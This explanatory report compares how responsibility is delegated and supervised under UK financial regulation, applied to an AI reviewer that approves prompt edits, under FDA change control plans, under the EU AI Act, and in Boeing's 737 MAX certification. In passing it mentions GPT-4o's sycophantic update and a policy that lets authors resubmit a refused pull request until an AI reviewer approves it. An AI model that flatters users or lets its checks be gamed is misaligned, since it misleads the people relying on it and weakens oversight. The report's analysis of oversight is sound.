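### What the Mills Review left to be worked out

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), which drew 140 written submissions, reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime, though many were considering how to keep complying as they automate more. Mills agreed that the regime still applies, but concluded that firms and regulators would have to work out how it operates as AI becomes more autonomous.

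Mills describes five roles a person can have alongside AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant makes the decision after AI gives a recommendation. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

An owner who lets an AI reviewer approve prompt edits becomes an observer of those edits rather than their approver. Reasonable steps then depend less on reading each edit carefully and more on setting good limits and noticing when the reviewer exceeds them. Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace in such systems, especially if the models change over time and the firm depends on outside suppliers.

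In July 2026 the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected some clarification of how the regime would apply to autonomous AI, and a guide to good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA published the guide on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026) and updated the page on 1 December. The guide uses examples from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab.

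*FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), a Latham & Watkins analysis, explains that a parliamentary committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of the year. Firms liked the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI, but they struggled to work out how the existing rules applied. The FCA's guidance covers governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers. It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The PRA had criticised Abarca for similar overreliance.

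Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the guide sheds little light on what regulators expect. Lawyers also expect the FCA to begin enforcement and warn that it has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

In November the FCA added a page for companies that want to offer AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build the AI or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in normal operation and under stress. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer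 control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits.

These statements settle who is responsible, but a bank still has to decide many practical matters for itself, such as how many edits to sample and how many errors an AI reviewer may make before a reasonable manager would switch it off.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore, by contrast, has a voluntary framework for organisations in any industry that deploy AI agents, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026. One of its four parts, on making people meaningfully accountable, recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among those who build, manage and use an agent, and choose which actions, such as payments or deletions, a person must approve first.

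Under the framework, organisations should also check whether human oversight remains effective, because people come to trust a system that usually works. This is more practical than "reasonable steps", and a UK bank could use it to decide what steps to take. But the framework is voluntary. It carries no penalty for a company that ignores it and gives regulators no particular executive to pursue. The UK regime does give them one, but it provides less guidance on how that executive should supervise an agent.

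### Applying the test to an AI reviewer

The retailer with the returns agent is outside the UK regime, so suppose a bank has a similar agent that answers questions about overdrafts. The head of retail banking is the senior manager responsible for it. The agent's prompt gets about 50 edits a week, and the head of retail banking wants an AI reviewer to approve the routine ones.

Rule 3 requires the delegate to be an appropriate *person*, and an AI reviewer is not a person. The bank could treat the reviewer as an automatic control and name a human delegate to operate it, perhaps the manager of the team that runs the agent. The owner can then oversee that manager under Rule 3. Rules 1 and 2 apply however the bank describes the reviewer, so the owner must still control it.

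The owner first requires a person to approve any edit about fees, eligibility, complaints or customers in difficulty. This protects customers only if the reviewer recognises such edits, so the team tests it on 60 old edits that staff had already marked as needing a person's approval. The reviewer sends 57 to a person and wrongly approves 3, a miss rate of 5%. About two such edits arrive each week, or 104 a year, so at that rate the reviewer would wrongly approve around five a year.

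The owner decides that five is too many. The team adds a fixed rule that sends any edit near words such as "fee" or "refund" to a person, and tests the combination on 60 different edits. This time it misses one, which suggests about two wrong approvals a year. Because the test is small, the true figure could be as high as eight. The owner accepts the risk on the condition that someone reads every approved edit by the end of the next working day.

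In March the supplier replaces the model. The owner suspends the reviewer's authority until the team has repeated the test. The PRA expected roughly the same of TSB in dealing with SABIS after the early problems. In April the next-day check finds that the reviewer approved an edit telling customers to complain in writing, although the bank also accepts complaints by phone. The owner asks why the check on complaints failed and learns that the edit never used the word "complaint". Until the team fixes this, people approve every edit to that part of the prompt.

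Then, in July, an edit gets through that overstates how much customers can borrow free of charge. The mistake is live for a day, and some customers pay fees they did not expect. The bank may have broken the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need. It should probably compensate those who paid the fees. But the owner could show that the reviewer had passed a relevant test, that the remaining risk was limited and deliberately accepted, and that earlier faults had led to changes.

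Suppose another bank suffers the same mistake, with identical losses for customers. The senior owner there delegated approval after seeing a demonstration, and has since received a quarterly email saying that the reviewer is performing well and that the team expects no problems from the new model. This owner can offer little except confidence in the team, much as Abarca could offer the board little except confidence in SABIS.

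### Records that would show reasonable steps

The first owner's defence depends on records made at the time. At Bashi AI, nobody could later tell which approvals the technical lead had actually decided on, and a senior manager with the same gap would find it hard to answer a regulator. The owner at the bank would want to keep:

- The limits on the reviewer's authority, with the date of each version and the name of whoever approved it.
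- The evidence for those limits. This means the test results themselves, including the misses, and the version of the model that the team tested. A summary saying that the reviewer "passed" is too close to SABIS's letter.
- The reports the owner received, and any questions the owner asked about them. A report that nobody opened is evidence against the owner.
- The exceptions, such as wrong approvals and edits that should have gone to a person, with what someone did about each one and when.
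- Every occasion on which the owner narrowed, suspended or withdrew the reviewer's authority, and the reason for restoring it.

The last record may be empty because the reviewer has worked well, because nobody was checking, or because nobody knows how to switch the reviewer off. The owner can reduce this doubt by suspending the reviewer for a day every few months and confirming that edits go to people instead. This also shows whether the bank still has enough people who can review them.

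Records can become a substitute for supervision. A bank's head of retail banking could sign a polished monthly report without reading it. The file would look excellent, but the manager might be unable to answer questions about it. An owner's follow-up questions are probably the best evidence of supervision in the file because they are harder to produce by routine, particularly when the answers led to a change.

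### The risk of creating a scapegoat

A critic could say that these rules only select someone to blame. The head of retail banking did not build the AI reviewer, cannot inspect the supplier's model, and may have learned about the March update from a newsletter. If the reviewer fails, the bank and the regulator can blame one person while the people who chose the supplier, cut the review team and set the deadlines carry on as before. Rundle's complaint supports this criticism, because a manager will struggle to meet a standard that nobody has explained.

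The TSB case partly fits this description. The board and its committees oversaw the migration, the bank had separate risk and audit teams, and Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager. Yet the only penalties in the PRA's notice are those against Abarca and the bank.

The PRA followed the usual view that the law tests whether a manager acted reasonably and does not make the manager guarantee the result. It found that Abarca's conduct fell outside the "range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, which implies that more than one response would have been acceptable. It also found that he could have asked for an update and questioned the suppliers' caveats in the 12 days between SABIS's letter and his own statement. He had real influence over the timetable too, since he had been instrumental in postponing the original migration date of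 November 2017.

The outcome still matters more than this reply implies. If the migration had gone smoothly, probably no one would have investigated his paragraph about SABIS, even though his conduct beforehand would have been the same. The PRA also considered the scale and length of the disruption when it set the fine. A careless owner will probably never hear from a regulator if their AI reviewer happens to make no serious mistakes, while a slightly careless owner may be investigated because theirs made one. Regulators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings much easier to see than they were at the time.

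The reasonableness test protects an owner who has control and uses it, but it is less reassuring for one who has responsibility without control. If the head of retail banking cannot change the reviewer's limits, see what it approved or switch it off, they have few reasonable steps left to take. The main one is to say so in writing, ask for those powers, and refuse to let the reviewer approve anything until the bank grants them. A bank that will not grant them should give the responsibility to whoever already has them, possibly the chief information officer.

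## Changes to medical AI that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine changes to medical AI before a company makes them, whereas the UK regulators examined TSB's precautions after its migration had failed. The company can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the test each one must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying each time.

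### The statute and the guidance

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device under US law, and its maker generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The maker normally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with retraining could therefore need a new application for every important update.

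Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed device and require the maker to give notice if the device does not work as intended. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.

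Many makers get authorisation by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The statute lets them compare it only with the version of the existing device from before any changes were made under a plan. Otherwise a new device could reach patients because it resembled a version that no regulator had examined.

The FDA's current guidance on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), this version says a plan must contain three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA's December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains each in detail.

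### What goes into a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The maker starts with the description of the modifications. In this case, the maker states that retraining will reduce false alarms and keep sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the software detects) within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether all hospitals will get the same version, and whether a person or software will implement each update. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates but suggests that makers limit how far these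 can go.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. The maker also compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. If it compared each version only with the previous one, and the test allowed a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity each time, five updates could all pass and together lose ten points. The maker plans how to tell users what has changed and how to monitor the device after release. The FDA also asks whether the maker will have criteria for going back to an earlier version.

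In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a good argument for assessing the combined effect, because each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

### Changes that need a new application

A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with more equipment, or better performance for a group of patients the device already serves. It cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also believes that most changes to its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, are too difficult to assess in advance. Its invented examples show where it draws the line:

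| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
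| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Better detection of abnormalities overall | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |

In the last example, the device was already authorised for children and had become better at examining some of them, but the maker still needs a new application because the plan did not include that change. The monitor's ability to predict instability was also unplanned, even though it resulted from retraining that followed the protocol. A maker therefore cannot justify a change under the plan just by showing that it is an improvement.

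The maker also has to carry out the test as planned. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients, as its plan allows. But it then has to use a reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) that differs from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new application, even though the plan included the change itself.

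If a planned change fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which would presumably include a corrupted test file. This rule is stricter than Mirage's policy, under which an author may be able to resubmit a refused pull request until the AI reviewer approves it. The rule still relies on the maker's honesty, because the maker investigates the cause.

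If a maker releases a significant change outside its plan without new authorisation, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop sales. The maker also generally needs a new application to change the plan itself, for the same reason that Mirage does not let its AI reviewer approve changes to the path list.

Within the plan, the maker acts as the delegate. It decides whether a change fits the plan, runs the test and judges the result, and the FDA does not have to review the change first. Federal quality rules require the maker to review, approve and document each change internally. The maker summarises the changes the next time it applies to the FDA for something else, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The maker is therefore responsible for every change, and its own records are the main evidence that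 each one passed.

### Fibresolve: one plan and one change

On 7 November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan for updates to Imvaria's Fibresolve. The software reads CT scans of the lungs and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease with no known cause. Specialists use it with other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy. According to the FDA's database, the application arrived on 30 June, so clearance took a little over four months. Without a plan, each major update could have required a similar wait.

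The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. Imvaria can replace Fibresolve's model without asking the regulator again, as long as the new one passes the agreed tests. Under AWS's tiers, several senior people would have to approve a new model however well it performed.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first such update, version 2. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria. Version 2 adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

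The team ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the software flags, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it doesn't flag.

| Measure | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
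| Change in specificity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +1.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed the test. Its worst plausible loss of sensitivity was 1.2 points, well within the 10-point margin. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them. That 8-to-2 split is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. The test only required version 2 to be not much worse than the earlier version, so version 2 would have passed without any improvement.

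To meet the 30% minimum sensitivity, the company must show statistically that the true figure is above 30%. With 83 patients and the usual 5% significance level, version 2 had to flag at least 33 of them. Version 1 had flagged 34, so version 2 could flag only one fewer patient than version 1. On this group of patients, the 30% minimum was much stricter than the 10-point margin. An owner who sets limits like these should work out the lowest result that would pass, because the percentage alone can make a limit look more lenient than it is.

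The result also depends on which patients are included. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues consider the 137 patients with thin-slice scans the most relevant, since Fibresolve is meant for scans of that quality. Among them, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so those scans alone do not establish that specificity is above 80%. Averages can also hide poor performance in some groups. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung function was still good.

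### Reusing the test

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot explain a difference in the results. It is also much cheaper than running a new clinical study for every update. But these patients' scans, which supported the original authorisation, date from 2005 to 2018. The FDA warned in its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* that the results might not generalise to more modern equipment. Version 2 could therefore pass the same test and still do worse on a newer scanner.

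Each time the developers reuse the test data, they may also learn what works on those 300 patients in particular. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation on new patients. For later updates, Imvaria could keep the old set for comparison and add recent scans that its developers have never seen.

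The timing of the plan is also unclear. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe it as part of Fibresolve's original marketing authorisation, which they date to 2024, but the FDA's letter shows the agency cleared it in November 2025. They also say the protocol set the 10-point margin in advance, but they do not say when they first ran version 2 on these patients. A margin is much better evidence if the company fixed it before seeing any results, so the record should include both dates.

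### What the public can see

More than 1,247 AI-enabled devices had FDA authorisation by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That total includes devices without a change plan. The FDA's database has a field showing whether a device has an authorised plan, so a researcher could count the devices that have one.

A count would not show how informative the plans are. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the test methods, the performance required and how users will hear about updates, leaving out trade secrets. Fibresolve's public summary lists the three kinds of change and the requirement that new versions be at least "non-inferior", but gives no numbers. A doctor who read it in November 2025 would not have learned that "non-inferior" allowed a margin of 10 points, which became public eight months later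 when people at the company published their paper.

This summary shows that a maker can have exact limits and publish only a general description of them. It is a single example, so it does not show how well other makers describe their plans. Inside a company, the owner should not accept a summary like this from a delegate, because "no worse than before" could mean a loss of one point or ten.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

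The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. The provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

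For systems that keep learning after they are sold, the Act expressly provides that a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. These requirements resemble the FDA's description and protocol, but the Act has no rules as specific as the FDA's on comparing versions or handling a failed test.

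The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. In the United States, the regulator reviews it. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses most medical devices that count as high-risk AI, but providers of many other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own. Such a provider could choose both the range of future changes and the test without outside approval.

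As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, has published guidance on change plans for software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

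### A routine change with a range and a test

In IT, a routine change is usually minor or familiar. The FDA's plans cover changes significant enough that they would otherwise need a new application. Makers can simply document minor changes without a plan. Under a plan, a change becomes routine because the maker and the regulator have agreed on its range and the test it must pass, and its size matters little.

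The retailer could use the same approach for its returns agent. Suppose the head of customer service lets others approve new wording for answers about delivery. The range covers text about delivery times and parcel tracking, and excludes new tools and anything about refunds. For the test, the team again counts refund promises in the agent's answers to stored customer questions, and an edit passes if the share of answers with such promises rises by no more than 2 percentage points.

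The team should measure those 2 points from the last version that the owner personally approved, so that small rises cannot add up unnoticed. The owner can approve a new baseline when there is a good reason for the rise, but the delegate cannot.

The owner would also copy the FDA's rule on failed tests, so that nobody can rerun a bad edit until it passes by luck.

### Where an agent is harder to bound

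Fibresolve is unusually easy to test. It takes one kind of scan and gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can be wrong in only two ways. Specialists had established the right answer for each of the 300 patients, using tissue samples for 94.7% of them. The FDA's invented examples are similarly narrow.

The returns agent can be wrong in many more ways. Even if it promises refunds no more often than before, it could become rude, reveal another customer's address or give bad advice about a faulty heater. Some failures are easy to count once someone has thought of them, but there is no agreed standard for testing others, such as putting unfair pressure on a customer. Customers also change what they ask, sometimes because of what the agent told them the day before.

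A company that rents its model, like the retailer, usually cannot describe how its supplier's next model will differ, whereas Imvaria can write the description of the modifications because it plans the changes to its own software. The retailer can still write the protocol and test the new model before switching, but it cannot say in advance what range of changes it has agreed to.

Regulators are still working out how to oversee generative AI in medicine. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency's discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but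 warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. In October, US and UK officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

An owner can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent does, which is easier than limiting what it says. If software blocks any refund above £50, the cap holds regardless of the prompt, so the owner can approve wording changes knowing the most a single refund can cost. The agent can still promise a customer £500, however, and the company may have to honour that promise.

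## Boeing employees who approve aircraft designs for the regulator

The FDA's change plans let a manufacturer approve its own updates in its own name. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve work on the agency's behalf. An engineer employed by Boeing can therefore confirm for the FAA that part of a Boeing design meets federal safety rules.

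The FAA calls this arrangement Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing held one while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Several official investigations followed. They mainly examined how the software had been approved, whereas the PRA in the TSB case examined whether one named manager had met a legal duty.

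### From the agency to the engineer

A company with an ODA does work that it would otherwise ask the agency to do, as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. A manufacturer may, for example, approve design changes to its own aircraft. The chain runs as follows:

1. The FAA decides whether to grant the ODA. FAA guidance calls it "a privilege, not a right". The agency considers its workload with the company, what it would gain, and whether it has the resources to manage the arrangement. It can suspend or end an ODA.
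2. The company sets up a separate unit with its own procedures manual. Under the regulation, published on the government's eCFR site, the manual must cover training, records, appointments and the company's audits of its own unit.
3. The unit's members make the findings. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's guide, explains that the company pays them but they answer to the FAA when they act for it. Their contact with the agency usually goes through a company employee called the ODA administrator.
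4. An FAA team supervises the unit and inspects the delegated work.

The FAA itself decides which safety rules apply to a new or changed design, and it issues the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. Much of the work in between is divided into certification plans, each of which sets out how the manufacturer will show that one part of the aircraft meets the rules. For each plan, the FAA can keep the work for its own engineers or delegate it to the company's unit and audit the results.

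The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed study of how this worked for the MAX. Its team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and none of the FAA participants had worked on certifying the MAX. The team found that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 were engineers, which left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. These engineers had to assess the plans the FAA kept for its own review and supervise the unit's work on the rest.

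### How MCAS grew

The MAX was the twelfth model that Boeing derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX risked failing the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

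During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, when the wings begin to lose lift, so it extended MCAS to cover low speeds. A tail surface has less effect at these speeds, so the software needed to move it further. Boeing raised the limit on each activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

Revision C of the software worked only at high speed. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, because it considered high speed the critical case.

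MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilot corrected it. An FAA review (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS and assumed they would respond within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. A full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

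The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a fault. Unlike an airline pilot, who expects a normal flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. NASA researchers had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the FAA's guidance assumed. In the MAX, the faulty sensor could also set off other warnings that distracted the crew from the moving stabilizer.

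Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016, after the software became more powerful, according to a certification timeline compiled by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020) and described in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In it, Boeing concluded that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds and did not send the revised assessment to the FAA.

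The probability calculation also depended on a generous assumption. Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", the level below catastrophic, so its probability had to be no higher than 1 in 10 million. The safety assessment multiplied the failure's probability by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was low enough. The review team thought the FAA had intended the 1-in-1,000 figure for choosing test flights, not for meeting this requirement.

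### What the FAA knew

In June 2013, Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system to avoid prompting the FAA to require more pilot training, which would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. Early meetings with the agency covered the software only briefly. Boeing indicated that MCAS would rarely activate, so it did not get a detailed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

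As the software became more powerful, the FAA was handing more of the certification to Boeing:

| Date | Certification plans delegated to Boeing | State of MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 (32%) | High speed only |
| Late 2016 | 79 of 91 (87%) | Low speed added, with larger movements |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 (100%) | Certified |

These are the inspector general's figures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the initial share closer to 40%, but also reports that the FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents and later delegated them.

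An agency can reasonably delegate more work late in a project if it has examined the difficult parts and found them sound. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment recommended delegation without knowing that MCAS had become more powerful. The official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know either. The FAA's test pilots knew because they had flown the aircraft with the change.

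Parts of the agency therefore had the information, but the people who needed it most did not. FAA engineers first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash and before the second in March. Several of them first received a full explanation of how it worked at that time.

### A classification that nobody reopened

The rules for changed aircraft made it easier to overlook the growth of MCAS. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must assess only the changes and the areas they affect. This saves a great deal of repeated work. For instance, a manufacturer does not have to retest the passenger seats just because it fits a new engine.

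The assessment left out the angle-of-attack sensor because Boeing had not changed it from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect how it worked. But the sensor affected MCAS, so a false reading that had been manageable on the older aircraft could now move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine areas "affecting a change".

A military tanker already used a version of MCAS, so Boeing's engineers did not regard the software as new, although the MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing reused a familiar function, extended it to another speed range, and kept a classification made before the extension. None of these decisions had to be absurd on its own. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effect.

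A more independent engineer in Boeing's unit might have challenged the old classification. But even that engineer would have needed a reason to review the whole system again, and the rule did not provide one.

### Delegates and their employer

Unit members have to be able to tell their employer that a design fails, even when doing so will delay the aircraft. FAA rules require the company to protect them from undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of such pressure on engineers working on the MAX and attributed it partly to conflicting priorities.

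Boeing's procedures also made it harder to speak to the FAA. A unit member with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. The member could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an approved method better, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. An engineer worried about a manager's reaction would probably hesitate to call.

The evidence that pressure affected MCAS is weaker. A 2015 survey by the inspector general found that many unit members felt undue pressure, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that none of the problems it identified related directly to work on the MAX. The investigators therefore had good reason to criticise the structure, but they did not show that any unit member approved MCAS against their own judgement. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure, HSToday reports.

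The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were independent enough.

### A supervisor who could not ask the right question

To understand MCAS, an FAA engineer would have had to piece together its description from several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the older 737. The plans and the early safety assessment did not mention that MCAS had been extended to operate at low speed. Some safety information also reached the agency too late to influence the design.

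More staff would have helped, since 24 engineers could not study everything that 1,500 people produced. But auditors who sample delegated work also have to know which parts deserve attention, and nothing in these papers identified MCAS as one of them, so even a sample twice as large could have missed it.

The review team believed that MCAS would probably have had a safer design if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. If the agency's specialists had understood the software, they would likely have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual feature. The team thought this would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team was judging in hindsight, but it identified a specific step that the agency skipped.

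Political leaders drew different conclusions from the record. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's engineers and management, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind it needed re-evaluation. Both views can be right, because the process allowed the FAA to delegate approval of a system that its own engineers did not understand.

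### Why the FAA delegates at all

The staffing figures that make the FAA's supervision look thin are also the best argument for delegation. The FAA office would have had to grow about 33-fold to match Boeing's unit, and many of the people with the right knowledge already worked for manufacturers. An engineer who has spent years on one flight-control system can often judge a change to it better than a generalist at the agency.

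Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The review team did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself, as long as the FAA stayed involved and supervised it properly. It also noted that only one passenger had died on US airlines in more than ten years. Delegation was common throughout that period. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is reckless, though it does not prove that delegation made flying safer.

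Some errors would have remained even if the FAA had kept the work. The four-second assumption came from the agency's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might well have accepted it. The agency's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but that information did not reach the engineers assessing it. Delegation made these weaknesses worse by removing a second group that might have questioned Boeing's analysis.

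### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to the MAX:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including systems that can move the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will respond.
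- The FAA approves new engineering unit members individually, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.
- The agency gets more staff for certification and oversight.

The law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

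The problem of cumulative change has been harder to fix. Two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021 were still open in mid-2026, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

### Taking back one power and returning it

The FAA let Boeing keep its ODA after the crashes but withdrew its right to issue airworthiness certificates. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate, and is separate from the type certificate that approves the design. The FAA took over this final check for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022.

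Boeing's production still had problems after the FAA took back the check. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX 9 in mid-air. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. One reason was that the FAA did not use data to choose which audits to do, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

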